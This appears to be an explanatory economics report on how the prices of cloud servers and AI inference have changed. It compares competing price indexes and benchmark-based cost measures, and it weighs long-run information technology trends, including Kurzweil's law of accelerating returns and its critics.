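Larger servers haven't lowered the price of a core. In a talk on their paper *Cloud Hardware Evolution Through the Looking Glass*, Steinert, Kuschewski and Leis (2026) compared a 20-core server from 2015 at about $2 an hour with a 448-core server from 2024 at $125 an hour. The price per core nearly tripled, although the newer server also has a very large amount of memory. Their summary was that "dollars per core stagnate".

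### What a cloud price contains besides chips

When Google tied its prices to Moore's law, sceptics pointed out that it also paid for staff, utilities and buildings, according to Latin Post's *Google's Cloud Prices To Follow Moore's Law From Now On, Pressuring Others*. O'Connor similarly lists maintenance, electricity, cooling, buildings and labour as costs for a company that runs its own data centre. None of these gets cheaper when transistors shrink, although more efficient chips do need less power for a given amount of work.

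Even constant costs of this kind can greatly slow a price's fall. Suppose that hardware makes up half the cost of a unit of computing and gets 25% cheaper every year, in the middle of Google's range, while the other half stays the same. The total falls by about 9% a year over the first five years, close to the 8% that Google complained of. Over the next five it falls by only 3% a year, because hardware is by then a small part of the total. The gap that Google found between hardware and cloud prices could therefore have arisen even if no provider raised its margin.

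The price depends partly on choices that have little to do with hardware. In the regressions by Byrne and colleagues, a machine running the free Linux operating system typically cost about 29% less than the same machine running Windows, which requires a licence. Machines in California cost about 14% more than those in Virginia.

Margins are harder to observe, but they must matter because prices vary so much between providers. Steinert and colleagues compared similar servers, each with 16 AMD cores and 128 gigabytes of memory.

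| Provider | Location | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | United States | $1.38 |
| Microsoft | United States | $1.38 |
| Google | United States | $1.35 |
| Oracle | United States | $0.59 |
| OVHcloud | Germany | $0.86 |
| Hetzner | Germany | $0.35 |

The three largest providers charge almost the same. Steinert and colleagues reject the explanation that competition has pushed their prices down to cost, because smaller companies charge much less. Amazon's price is 3.9 times Hetzner's, so a customer could gain more by switching provider than by waiting ten years for Amazon's processors to improve. Part of the difference pays for more locations, faster networks and a much wider choice of server types, but these seem unlikely to explain all of it.

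In 2014, Cole suspected that once the price war had driven out smaller providers, the survivors would settle on a comfortable price and the rapid cuts would end. The rapid cuts did end, at least for ordinary servers, but cheaper rivals survived.

Discounts affect the bill as much as the choice of provider does. *Evaluating HPC-Style CPU Performance and Cost in Virtualized Cloud Infrastructures* (Tharwani, Aggarwal and Purkayastha, 2025) compared small servers of equal size at four providers. For servers with Intel or AMD chips, Amazon, Microsoft and Google charged 27% to 38% less per hour to customers who committed for a year. A 38% discount is worth more than four years of progress at the rate that *Cloudspecs* found for processors.

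Hourly prices can also mislead when machines differ in speed. Tharwani and colleagues ran the same set of scientific programs on each server. On servers with Arm-based processors, which include Graviton, the job cost 11 cents at Amazon's standard prices and 32 cents at Google's. Google's Arm server was slightly cheaper per hour than its AMD server, but it took more than three times as long as Amazon's Arm server to finish.

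Byrne and colleagues used only standard prices, as did Steinert and colleagues. Leaving out discounts makes little difference to a long-run trend if discounts stay about the same size. But while a customer is moving from standard prices to yearly commitments, the prices they pay fall faster than the index.

### Why rents can rise while chips improve

Performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 50% a year, much faster than that of ordinary servers. Amazon's servers show the same contrast. For 32-bit arithmetic, the newest GPU servers in *Cloudspecs* offered 4.7 times as much performance per dollar as an earlier generation, and those with Amazon's Trainium2 chip offered 15.7 times as much. However, Steinert and colleagues noted in their talk that Trainium2 servers had limited availability.

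Rents for existing chips can rise even while new chips offer better value. Suppose an old chip does one unit of work an hour and costs its owner $2 an hour in total, including the purchase price and power. A new chip does two units an hour for $3, so the cost per unit has fallen from $2 to $1.50.

If new chips are plentiful, competition pushes the price of a unit towards $1.50, so the old chip rents for only $1.50 an hour. Its owner loses money on the original purchase but will keep renting it out as long as the rent covers the running costs.

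Suppose that customers want more work done than all the existing chips can do. They bid up the price until some give up, say at $2.50 a unit. The old chip then rents for $2.50 an hour, 25% more than before, and the new one for $5. Buyers of the new chip get a third more performance per dollar than before, but renters pay more for each unit of work. The high rents encourage owners to order more chips, but rents don't fall until factories have delivered the chips and data centres have the power to run them.

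Demand was growing quickly in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend more than $615 billion on capital investment that year, about 70% more than in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloud earnings bring capex clarity, concern and confusion* (2026). *Rising AI Costs Are Becoming a Problem For Even Investors* (Palazzolo, 2026) reported that companies as large as Uber had used up their AI budgets for the year within months. High spending does not by itself push up rents, though, because most of that investment adds to the supply of computing, and rents depend on whether supply grows faster than demand.

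Posted prices are a poor indicator of a shortage. Amazon's standard prices go years without changing, so a shortage may first appear as a waiting list. Prices change much sooner in its spot market, where customers bid for spare machines, but Steinert and colleagues left spot prices out of their study because they vary so much with short-term availability. Customers with long commitments may not notice a shortage until their contracts run out.

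A memory shortage would raise costs differently, by making new servers more expensive to build. If memory makes up 30% of a server's cost and memory prices double, the server costs 30% more. At the rate of improvement reported in *Cloudspecs*, that increase would cancel more than two years of progress in processors. Steinert and colleagues report a roughly threefold fall in memory prices, but their record ends in January 2025, so anyone extending it to forecast server costs would need to check prices since then.

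## The price and capacity of AI services

Most people who use AI never rent a chip. They send text to a company that runs a trained model for them, which engineers call inference, and they often pay by the token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word. Price lists give dollars per million tokens, usually with a higher rate for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. An answer therefore costs

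tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price

A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per answer if it writes more of them. Suppose a model costs $1 per million tokens read and $4 per million written. If it reads 1,000 tokens and writes 5,000 to answer a question, the answer costs 2.1 cents. If a second model costs half as much per token but writes 15,000 tokens to answer the same question, its answer costs 3.05 cents.

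*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median token price fell from about $30 per million in early 2023 to under $0.50 three years later, or at least 3.9-fold a year. But the two medians describe different products. Prices in the same data range from $0.01 to $150, so the median drops when companies launch many small, cheap models, even if the good ones cost as much as before.

### The cheapest way to reach a fixed score

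Epoch AI avoids this problem by fixing the quality of the answers and letting the model vary. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) defines the price of thought as the cost for an AI to reach a particular score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. For each date, the study uses the lowest cost of reaching that score, counting both the number of tokens used and their price. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess.

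The summary *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. A model that OpenAI released on January 31, 2025 could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop in cost.

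The 725-fold fall in 18 months is an extreme case. On average, the cost of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, which amounts to a 47-fold fall over 18 months.

| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
| Game-based puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| A score that AI has only just reached | 66% | 75-fold |
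| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

The last two rows matter most for forecasting. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can charge a premium, and that competition and better technology then quickly bring the price down. If the rate of decline slows evenly on a logarithmic scale, the cost of a newly reached score falls about 350-fold in its first two years, about twice the drop that a steady 13-fold a year would produce, and then by less than fivefold a year. Applying the 13-fold average to a task that AI learned to do years ago therefore overestimates how fast its price will fall.

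Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in the cost of using AI models. The performance per dollar of AI chips grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, which on a logarithmic scale is about a sixth of a 13-fold annual fall in cost. The rest has to come from models that need less computing for the same results, software that uses the chips better, or lower margins.

### How much is due to better algorithms

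Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They took the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied it by the lowest price on offer, using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted this equation:

ln(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) + β₂ × t

Here s is the share of questions the model got right and t is time in years. The term in s holds performance constant, so β₂ measures how fast the cost of a given score changes. The main estimates leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

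To isolate the effect of technology, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. The researchers therefore attributed the difference between the trend for all models and the trend for open-weight ones to competition. They also allowed for a 30% annual fall in hardware costs and attributed what was left to algorithms.

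| | GPQA Diamond | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in cost, all models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Yearly fall in cost, open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Share due to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Share due to hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Share due to algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The first row is the product of the last three, apart from rounding. The paper's summary figures are 5- to 10-fold a year for the total and about 3-fold for the contribution of algorithms. The 90% confidence interval for the total on GPQA Diamond is 2.4- to 11.5-fold. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, the estimate is 4.7-fold, but the data are too sparse to rule out no progress.

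"Algorithms" here means whatever is left over, including better training data and the training of small models on the output of large ones. The 3-fold figure also applies only to the best-value open models. Across all the open-weight models in the data, the cost of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have achieved, though that estimate is also imprecise.

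Gundlach and colleagues agree with Epoch AI that the most demanding scores get cheaper fastest. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a score in the top band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band.

### An index for the whole market

Buyers get these large price falls if they always switch to the cheapest model that is good enough. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures the prices of all the models on sale, good value or not, with a hedonic index much like those economists have made for cloud servers. Its main results cover January 2025 to July 2026.

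Cloud providers list the speed and memory of their servers, but AI models have no equivalent specification for quality. Zhu estimated quality from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, using a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who took different exams on one scale. The price index uses these estimates to compare prices at constant capability.

Zhu reports the results as logarithmic rates, in which a rate r is an ordinary yearly fall of 1 − e^(−r).

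The matched-model index, which follows the price of each existing model, fell by 0.07 log points a year, or 7%. The hedonic index fell by 0.51, or 40%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. In the paper's first version, from August 2026, the hedonic figure was 0.73, or 52%. Zhu lowered it after realizing that the final month's prices came from a different source, which had created a false drop. Among the 203 models priced in both July and August, the median price change was zero.

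The 0.51 breaks down into two parts:

change in quality-adjusted price = change in average price − (price of capability × change in average capability)

The average listed price rose by 0.07 a year. Average capability rose by almost one standard deviation a year, which was worth 0.58 at the going price of capability, so the net change was 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year. Buyers therefore gained entirely through new models that offered more for about the same money, as when Amazon launched faster servers at old prices. Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

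### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | Period | Yearly fall | As a percentage | Logarithmic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, cheapest way to reach a score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold | 92% | 2.56 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best-value models | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 80–90% | 1.6–2.3 |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted price per token | 2025–mid-2026 | 1.7-fold | 40% | 0.51 |
| Zhu, same models over time | 2025–mid-2026 | 1.07-fold | 7% | 0.07 |

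In the same 18 months in which the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold, Zhu's hedonic index fell only about 2.1-fold.

One reason is that most models on sale are not the cheapest for their quality, and Zhu's index counts them all equally. This doesn't explain everything, because Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token for a fixed level of capability, and it too fell far less than 13-fold. It fell by 37% a year for the median level of January 2025, and by 57% a year for the level that only the top quarter of models reached then.

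Part of the remaining difference is probably because several models had already passed those levels by January 2025, so the steepest part of the fall was over. The breadth of the tests also matters, because Zhu's scale averages over many of them, and the cheapest model that can pass one science exam may not be the cheapest for general use.

The period studied probably also affects the measured rate of decline. An OECD index that Zhu cites fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or about 59% a year, although it also covers other kinds of AI, such as image generation. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar reason for finding slower declines than Epoch AI's earlier study, which began in 2023. They add that they counted tokens, which that study did not. Recent models write much more text to answer the same question, which offsets some of the fall in token prices.

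The measured fall in prices also depends heavily on which models people use. For 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes customers' requests to many providers, Zhu found that quality-adjusted prices fell 7-fold in 2025 when every model counted equally and about 22-fold when models were weighted by tokens used. The sample is small and its users probably switch models more readily than most, but the result suggests that the unweighted index understates how much active buyers gained.

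The cost of a well-defined task should therefore fall several-fold a year for buyers willing to change models, at least while the task is still fairly new to AI. It should barely change for buyers who stay with one model.

### Prices below cost

All of these figures are prices, and investors may be paying part of the cost. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, argued that the curve would look much flatter if it included AI companies' losses. Zhu likewise warns that list prices may differ greatly from costs.

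A constant subsidy doesn't change how fast prices fall, because a price that is always 30% below cost falls as fast as the cost does. Only a growing subsidy would exaggerate the trend. If companies charged twice their costs in 2023 and half their costs in 2026, that would account for a 4-fold fall over three years, or about 1.6-fold a year, and costs would still have fallen 8-fold a year. Subsidies therefore can't plausibly explain most of Epoch AI's result. They could explain most of Zhu's, because a shift from selling at cost to selling at half of cost would produce nearly all of the fall in that index.

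Prices for open-weight models also suggest that subsidies alone don't explain the decline. The best-value open models fell in price by a factor of about 4.6 a year, even though hosts that compete to run someone else's model have less reason to accept losses for years. Subsidies matter more for predicting a customer's bill, because a company that has to become profitable can raise its prices even while its costs keep falling.

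### Leaked test questions

Benchmark questions often end up on the internet and then in training data, a problem known as contamination. A model trained on the questions scores higher than its ability warrants. If newer models have seen more of them, quality appears to improve faster than it does, which also exaggerates the fall in the price of a given level of quality.

Zhu checked for contamination in the ten older benchmarks that link early and recent models on the capability scale. Nine had enough data to test, and in six of them, models released in different years got different scores even when their general ability was the same. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

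Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six benchmarks. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings, but the index changed a great deal. The table shows results for three ways of handling the uncertainty in each model's capability.

| Treatment of uncertain capability estimates | Yearly fall, all ten benchmarks | Yearly fall, without the suspect six |
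|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the plausible range (Zhu's main method) | 40% | 29% |
| Uncertain estimates moved towards the average | 53% | 30% |
| Estimates taken at face value | 59% | 32% |

The index can change even when the models' ranking doesn't, because it also depends on how far apart their scores are. Doubling every score would not change the index, since each point of capability would then be worth half as much, but widening some gaps more than others can. If the estimates are taken at face value, dropping the six benchmarks left the growth in average capability almost unchanged but halved the extra price that buyers paid for a more capable model, so the same improvement counted for half as much. Without the six, the interval for Zhu's main method also includes zero, so the data no longer firmly establish any fall.

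Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues face the same risk because both use GPQA Diamond. A developer could even tune a small model for that kind of exam without making it much more useful. Roodman and Bye accept that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market and ask readers not to treat their numbers as exact.

### The cost of a finished task

Customers mostly care about the cost of completing a task, which could change very differently from the price of reaching a benchmark score. Zhu tried to measure the cost per task by multiplying each model's price by the tokens it needs for a fixed set of tasks, but has withdrawn the result reported in the paper's first version. The token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so two-thirds of the observations apply them to earlier months. Depending on the method, the quality-adjusted price per task rose by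 120% a year or fell by 38%, and none of the estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. The series also includes only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices, so it can't be used to check the 13-fold figure.

Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, commenting as Mira, pointed out that real work also involves failed attempts, automatic checks and a person who approves the result. If a job needs $1 of AI and $9 of an employee's time to check it, making the AI 13 times cheaper lowers the total cost from $10 to $9.08, or by 9%. The saving could be much larger if better models also need less checking, but a price index for tokens doesn't measure that.

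Customers who always want the best model have seen costs rise. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their three benchmarks went up 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models are larger and write much longer chains of reasoning. They cite the roughly $3,000 per task that OpenAI spent running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The cost of reaching a fixed score can fall at the same time. If each unit of computing gets 10 times cheaper, but a slightly better answer takes 100 times as much of it, the better answer costs 10 times as much. On GPQA Diamond, the best-value models improved only about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of running the test constant.

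### How much inference the world's chips can do

Prices don't show how much AI work the world could do in total. Memory and the links between chips, rather than arithmetic speed, often limit inference, so the combined arithmetic speed of all existing AI chips is an imperfect measure of this capacity.

When a model reads a long document, it can process many tokens at once, which keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy. But it writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with stored results for all the text so far. Chips that share a large model must also exchange partial results for every token.

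AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, depend even more on memory. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that this kind of work now dominates commercial inference. An agent rereads its entire history at each step, so providers store the results of earlier steps to avoid repeating the arithmetic. In the agent work that the paper describes, more than 95% of the tokens the model read came from such a store. The chips do not have to process these tokens again, but memory still has to hold and deliver the stored results.

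In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). An invented example shows why such a measure can differ so much from arithmetic speed. Each of the first three rows gives the number of tokens per second that a chip could generate if the factor in that row were its only limit.

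| | Old chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Limit set by arithmetic | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Limit set by memory | 400 | 600 |
| Limit set by links | 200 | 800 |
| Actual speed | 200 | 600 |

The new chip has twice the arithmetic speed of the old one but generates three times as many tokens. Faster links would not increase token output further, because memory is now the limit.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) combined the index with chip sales data and calculated that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic speed therefore supported about 77% more agent work than a year earlier.

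Memory alone probably didn't cause this, since the memory bandwidth that a dollar buys has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Better links between chips are a likelier cause. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems connect 72 chips closely enough to work almost as one, while its earlier servers typically connected eight. If better links were the cause, some of the gain came from a single change of product, as did the 2025 jump in chips' performance per dollar, and it may not recur every year.

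The 4.6-fold figure describes what the chips could do if their owners used them to run agents. Sales data don't show how many of the chips are training new models instead. The figure also depends on the type of work, and might be quite different for short questions and answers.

Capacity for a fixed task grows even faster, because better algorithms reduce the computing each task needs. If Gundlach and colleagues' 3-fold yearly gain applied to agents, the same chips could complete about 14 times as many tasks of constant difficulty as a year earlier. Capacity for the hardest tasks may not grow at all. Running the best model cost at least 3 times as much each year while a dollar bought about 1.5 times as much computing, so each run used at least 4.5 times as much computing. A 4.6-fold rise in capacity would therefore barely keep the number of such runs constant.

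Supply may be falling behind demand. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A shortage could raise the price of using existing models, as it can raise rents for existing chips. Zhu's index did stop falling in the first seven months of 2026, which is consistent with a shortage. But the index moves mainly when important new models arrive, so a lack of such launches could also explain the pause.

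## Whether storing, sending and processing information follow one trend

Transistors, optical fibres, rented servers and AI models have each improved at their own pace, and each has slowed down or sped up at times. Defenders of a general law expect this because they think each device improves for a while and is then replaced by another, while performance on the task they share, such as storing information, improves steadily. A fair test would have to measure performance on the task in the same way for every device.

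### Measuring the job instead of the device

In 2006, Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of MIT sorted what technology does with information into three functions: storing it, sending it, and transforming it, which mostly means calculating. For each function they chose one measure of performance and one of performance per dollar, in 2004 dollars.

| Function | Performance | Performance per dollar | Technologies, from oldest to newest |
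|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | Bits per unit of volume | Bits per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Sending | Bits per second | Bits per second, per kilometre and dollar | Single cables, coaxial cables, optical cables |
| Transforming | Instructions per second | Instructions per second per dollar | Mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits |

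Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee included only devices that beat every earlier one, so they did not have to find every machine ever sold.

In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series. They report annual progress of 19–37% for information technology, with little variation within any one function, and only 3–13% for the matching energy technologies. They found no clear sign of levelling off in either group. The lines continue through several changes of device, which supports part of the general claim, but their slopes differ. Performance rises about sixfold in a decade at 19% a year, and about 23-fold at 37%.

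Radio is a harder case. *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport and its Role in the Evolving Internet* (Amaya and Magee, 2008) applied the same method to wireless technology from the telegraph of 1895 onwards. Its percentages are logarithmic rates, which the table converts.

| Wireless measure | Reported rate | Ordinary yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data rate, 1895–1979 | 5.2% | 5.3% | 13 years |
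| Data rate, after 1979 | 51.2% | 67% | 1.4 years |
| Data rate per unit of radio spectrum | 15.4% | 17% | 4.5 years |
| Data rate per unit of area covered | 33.2% | 39% | 2.1 years |

A single line through all the data rates accounts for 65% of the variation, while two lines, one on each side of a break, account for 98% and 91% of it in their own periods. Amaya and Magee put the break at the arrival of cellular networks, which divide a region into small cells so that distant cells can reuse the same frequencies. Extending the older line from 1979 to 2005 would have predicted about a fourfold rise in data rates, but on the newer line they rose about 600,000-fold. So a trend can last 84 years and still mislead a forecaster, even when it tracks a function rather than a particular device. Amaya and Magee were wary of extending the trend in coverage, because a cell smaller than a person would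 have little use.

### Faster than exponential

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, went back to the six original series and let the lines bend. Their curve follows from a simple rule for the yearly gain in performance y:

yearly gain = β × y^(1 − λ)

If λ is zero, the gain is proportional to the level already reached, which is ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time. If λ is negative, the gain grows faster than the level, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. The estimated λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series. The analysis allowed for the tendency of neighbouring points to miss the line in the same direction, which a simple regression ignores.

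Suppose, for illustration, that a technology's doubling time is six years in 1900 and shortens by 0.05 years every year, reaching three and a half years in 1950 and one year in 2000. Performance then rises about 1,800-fold in the first half-century and 35 million-fold in the second, whereas exponential growth would multiply it by the same factor in both. The doubling time reaches zero in 2020, when the formula gives infinite performance.

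Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and the curve has to stop fitting the data before that date. Nagy and colleagues cite a 1960 paper in which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to world population and put the date in the title, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Population growth began to slow within about a decade. For information technology, Nagy and colleagues found the margin of error too wide for the dates to be meaningful.

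A short series can't reveal this kind of bend. In the invented example, if a straight line on a logarithmic chart joins the values for 1950 and 1960, the true curve lies only 4% below it at the midpoint. No one would notice that gap in data as rough as those for early computers. Over the whole century, the gap at the midpoint is about 140-fold, which even poor data would show. For this reason, Farmer and Lafond (2015) suggest in *How predictable is technological progress?* that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of 50 years or less. Many of the cost series they study have just 15 or 20 points.

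A century of data still doesn't settle which curve is right. Nagy and colleagues compared four: a plain exponential, the curve described above, two exponentials joined at a break, and a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. A more flexible curve always fits better, so they scored each one with the Bayesian information criterion, where a lower score is better:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

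k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of data points, and the likelihood is how probable the curve makes the data. With 50 points, an extra parameter is worth adding only if it makes the data about seven times as probable. The plain exponential did worse than the alternatives. The two joined exponentials did better than the bending curve in five of six comparisons, but the margins were too small to decide between them. All the curves are close together over the past data but diverge widely when extended. The joined exponentials are also an unsafe guide to the future, because accepting one break leaves no reason to rule out another.

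Developments since then are evidence against shrinking doubling times. Even for AI chips, the fastest-improving kind of computing hardware, performance per dollar now takes nearly twice as long to double as it did in Nordhaus's series around 1990. Growth in fibre capacity has also slowed. The faster-than-exponential pattern seems to fit the twentieth century fairly well, but extending it would have given a poor forecast of progress since then.

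### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ten years before that statistical work, Kurzweil (2001) offered a bold explanation of the long trend in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argues that technology evolves, and that its evolution speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. Progress with any one method follows an S-curve: it starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off as the method runs out of potential. Engineers then switch to a new method and start another S-curve. By his count, computing was on its fifth method, the integrated circuit.

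Ray Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curved upward on a logarithmic chart because the doubling time shortened. Computing per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over as the sixth computing technology.

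A short model accounts for the acceleration. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and N the amount spent on computing. Kurzweil assumes that

V = C₁ × W

yearly gain in W = C₂ × N × V

With constant spending, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current level, so it grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, the proportional growth rate does too, and knowledge grows double-exponentially.

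The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that doubling knowledge doubles computing power. If power instead grew with the square root of knowledge, because the easy ideas come first, then with constant spending it would rise by the same amount every year, not exponentially. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because separate inventions multiply each other's effects. That is a fair point about inventions, but it doesn't show that knowledge produces new inventions at a constant rate. The acceleration also depends on exponential growth in spending, and would level off if spending did.

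Kurzweil gave a formula for the curve he fitted:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

For 2025, Ray Kurzweil's 2001 projection implies that calculations per dollar double about every 11 months, roughly twice the pace of AI chips. He also forecast that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain. By Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 of AI chips bought about 90 trillion 16-bit operations per second at the end of 2025. Even doubled to allow for inflation since 2001, that is less than a hundredth of what he forecast. His forecast of three-dimensional circuits has been more accurate, though the stacking that chipmakers plan so far won't restore the old pace of improvement, let alone exceed it.

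### What the critics object to

The early part of the chart depends heavily on which machines are chosen. Kurzweil's doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 gives a gain of about 10,000-fold, while Nordhaus's rates for the same forty years imply about 12-fold, nearly all of it after 1945. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, agrees with Kurzweil and says that Moore's 1965 forecast continued a 10-million-fold improvement over the previous 50 years. Nordhaus's rates give about 8,000-fold for the same period.

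The most likely reason is that Kurzweil and Magee follow outstanding machines, while Nordhaus covers many ordinary commercial ones. Kurzweil's examples include a British wartime code-breaking machine that was never for sale. Both choices are defensible, but Kurzweil's points show a smooth acceleration through several technologies, while Nordhaus's show almost no progress before the 1940s. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, in *transcending moores law* (2009), writes that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars meaningfully changed the long-term trajectory. That is true of Kurzweil's chart, but in Nordhaus's series the trend changes at almost exactly the time of the Second World War.

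Jurvetson also warned Nagy and colleagues that anyone who splits a long series into segments can tell whatever story they like. They responded by letting a statistical procedure choose the breaks. This keeps them from picking convenient years, although the result still depends on which machines are in the data.

Survivorship is a related problem. In a 2005 book Kurzweil wrote that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace". Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, checked several aspects. Computations per dollar still fitted the claim when they wrote. Processor clock speeds had stopped growing exponentially in 2004, and a chart in Kurzweil's own book, based on an industry roadmap from 2002, had projected growth in clock speeds until 2016. The main memory chips in computers, known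 as DRAM, had slowed in stages:

| Period | Growth in capacity per DRAM chip | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| About two decades before 1998 | 4-fold every three years | 59% |
| From 1998 | 2-fold every two years | 41% |
| 2006–2010 | 2-fold in four years | 19% |

Hard drives had been getting cheaper per gigabyte for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose, then stayed comparatively flat. A chart of world-record low prices shows such an increase only as a gap, because no new record is set when the price goes up.

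Rieber and Muehlhauser accept that Kurzweil mostly cares about performance per dollar, and they think that is reasonable. But dropping each measure as it stalls is the selective use of data that Tuomi objected to. Rieber and Muehlhauser also think that part of the disagreement between Kurzweil and Tuomi came from a loose use of the word "exponential". Kurzweil answered Tuomi by comparing a multimillion-dollar computer he had used at MIT in 1967 with a $2,000 one that was 4,000 times as fast. Tuomi had not denied that computers had improved, only that the improvement was exponential. Two data points can't settle that, because curves of almost any shape can pass through them.

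The historian Michael Bess raises the last objection in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, where he argues that every exponential process in the real world eventually exhausts or disrupts itself. Kurzweil agrees that this is true of any single method, but he thinks the process as a whole draws on better tools and human ingenuity, which don't run out. He also thinks computing won't approach the physical limits of matter and energy this century.

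He may be right about the physics. Critics have often set the limit far too low. Magee gives the example of an S-curve fitted to Moore's original data, which would have levelled off below 10,000 components per chip. By 2008, chips had about a billion. The cost of building a chip factory is a nearer limit. Nagy and colleagues quote Jurvetson's observation that it doubles every three years, or tenfold in a decade.

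### The world's total capacity

Record performances show what the best device can do. Another way to test for a common trend is to add up the capacity of every device in use. Hilbert and López did this for 1986 to 2007 in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011). They tracked 60 kinds of technology, from vinyl records and X-ray films to mobile phones, using more than 1,100 sources.

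Adding up the information in newspapers and on hard drives requires a common unit. "The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information" converts stored and communicated information into optimally compressed bits, the smallest number of bits that could hold the same content with the best compression available. Otherwise a badly compressed video would count as more information than a well-compressed copy of it. For storage, the paper counts what all the devices could hold, and for communication, what people actually sent or received. It measures computing in instructions per second.

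Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information*, slightly revised the growth rates.

| Capacity | Growth per year, 2011 paper | Growth per year, revised | Doubling time, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose computing | – | 86% | 1.1 years |
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 61% | 1.5 years |
| Two-way communication (phones, internet) | 28% | 28% | 2.8 years |
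| Storage | 23% | 25% | 3.1 years |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 7% | 10 years |

At the growth rates published in 2011, the world had about 190 times as much general-purpose computing for each stored byte in 2007 as in 1986. Storage also grew relative to communication. The world's storage could have held less than 1% of the information that people sent and received in 1986, and 16% of what they sent and received in 2007.

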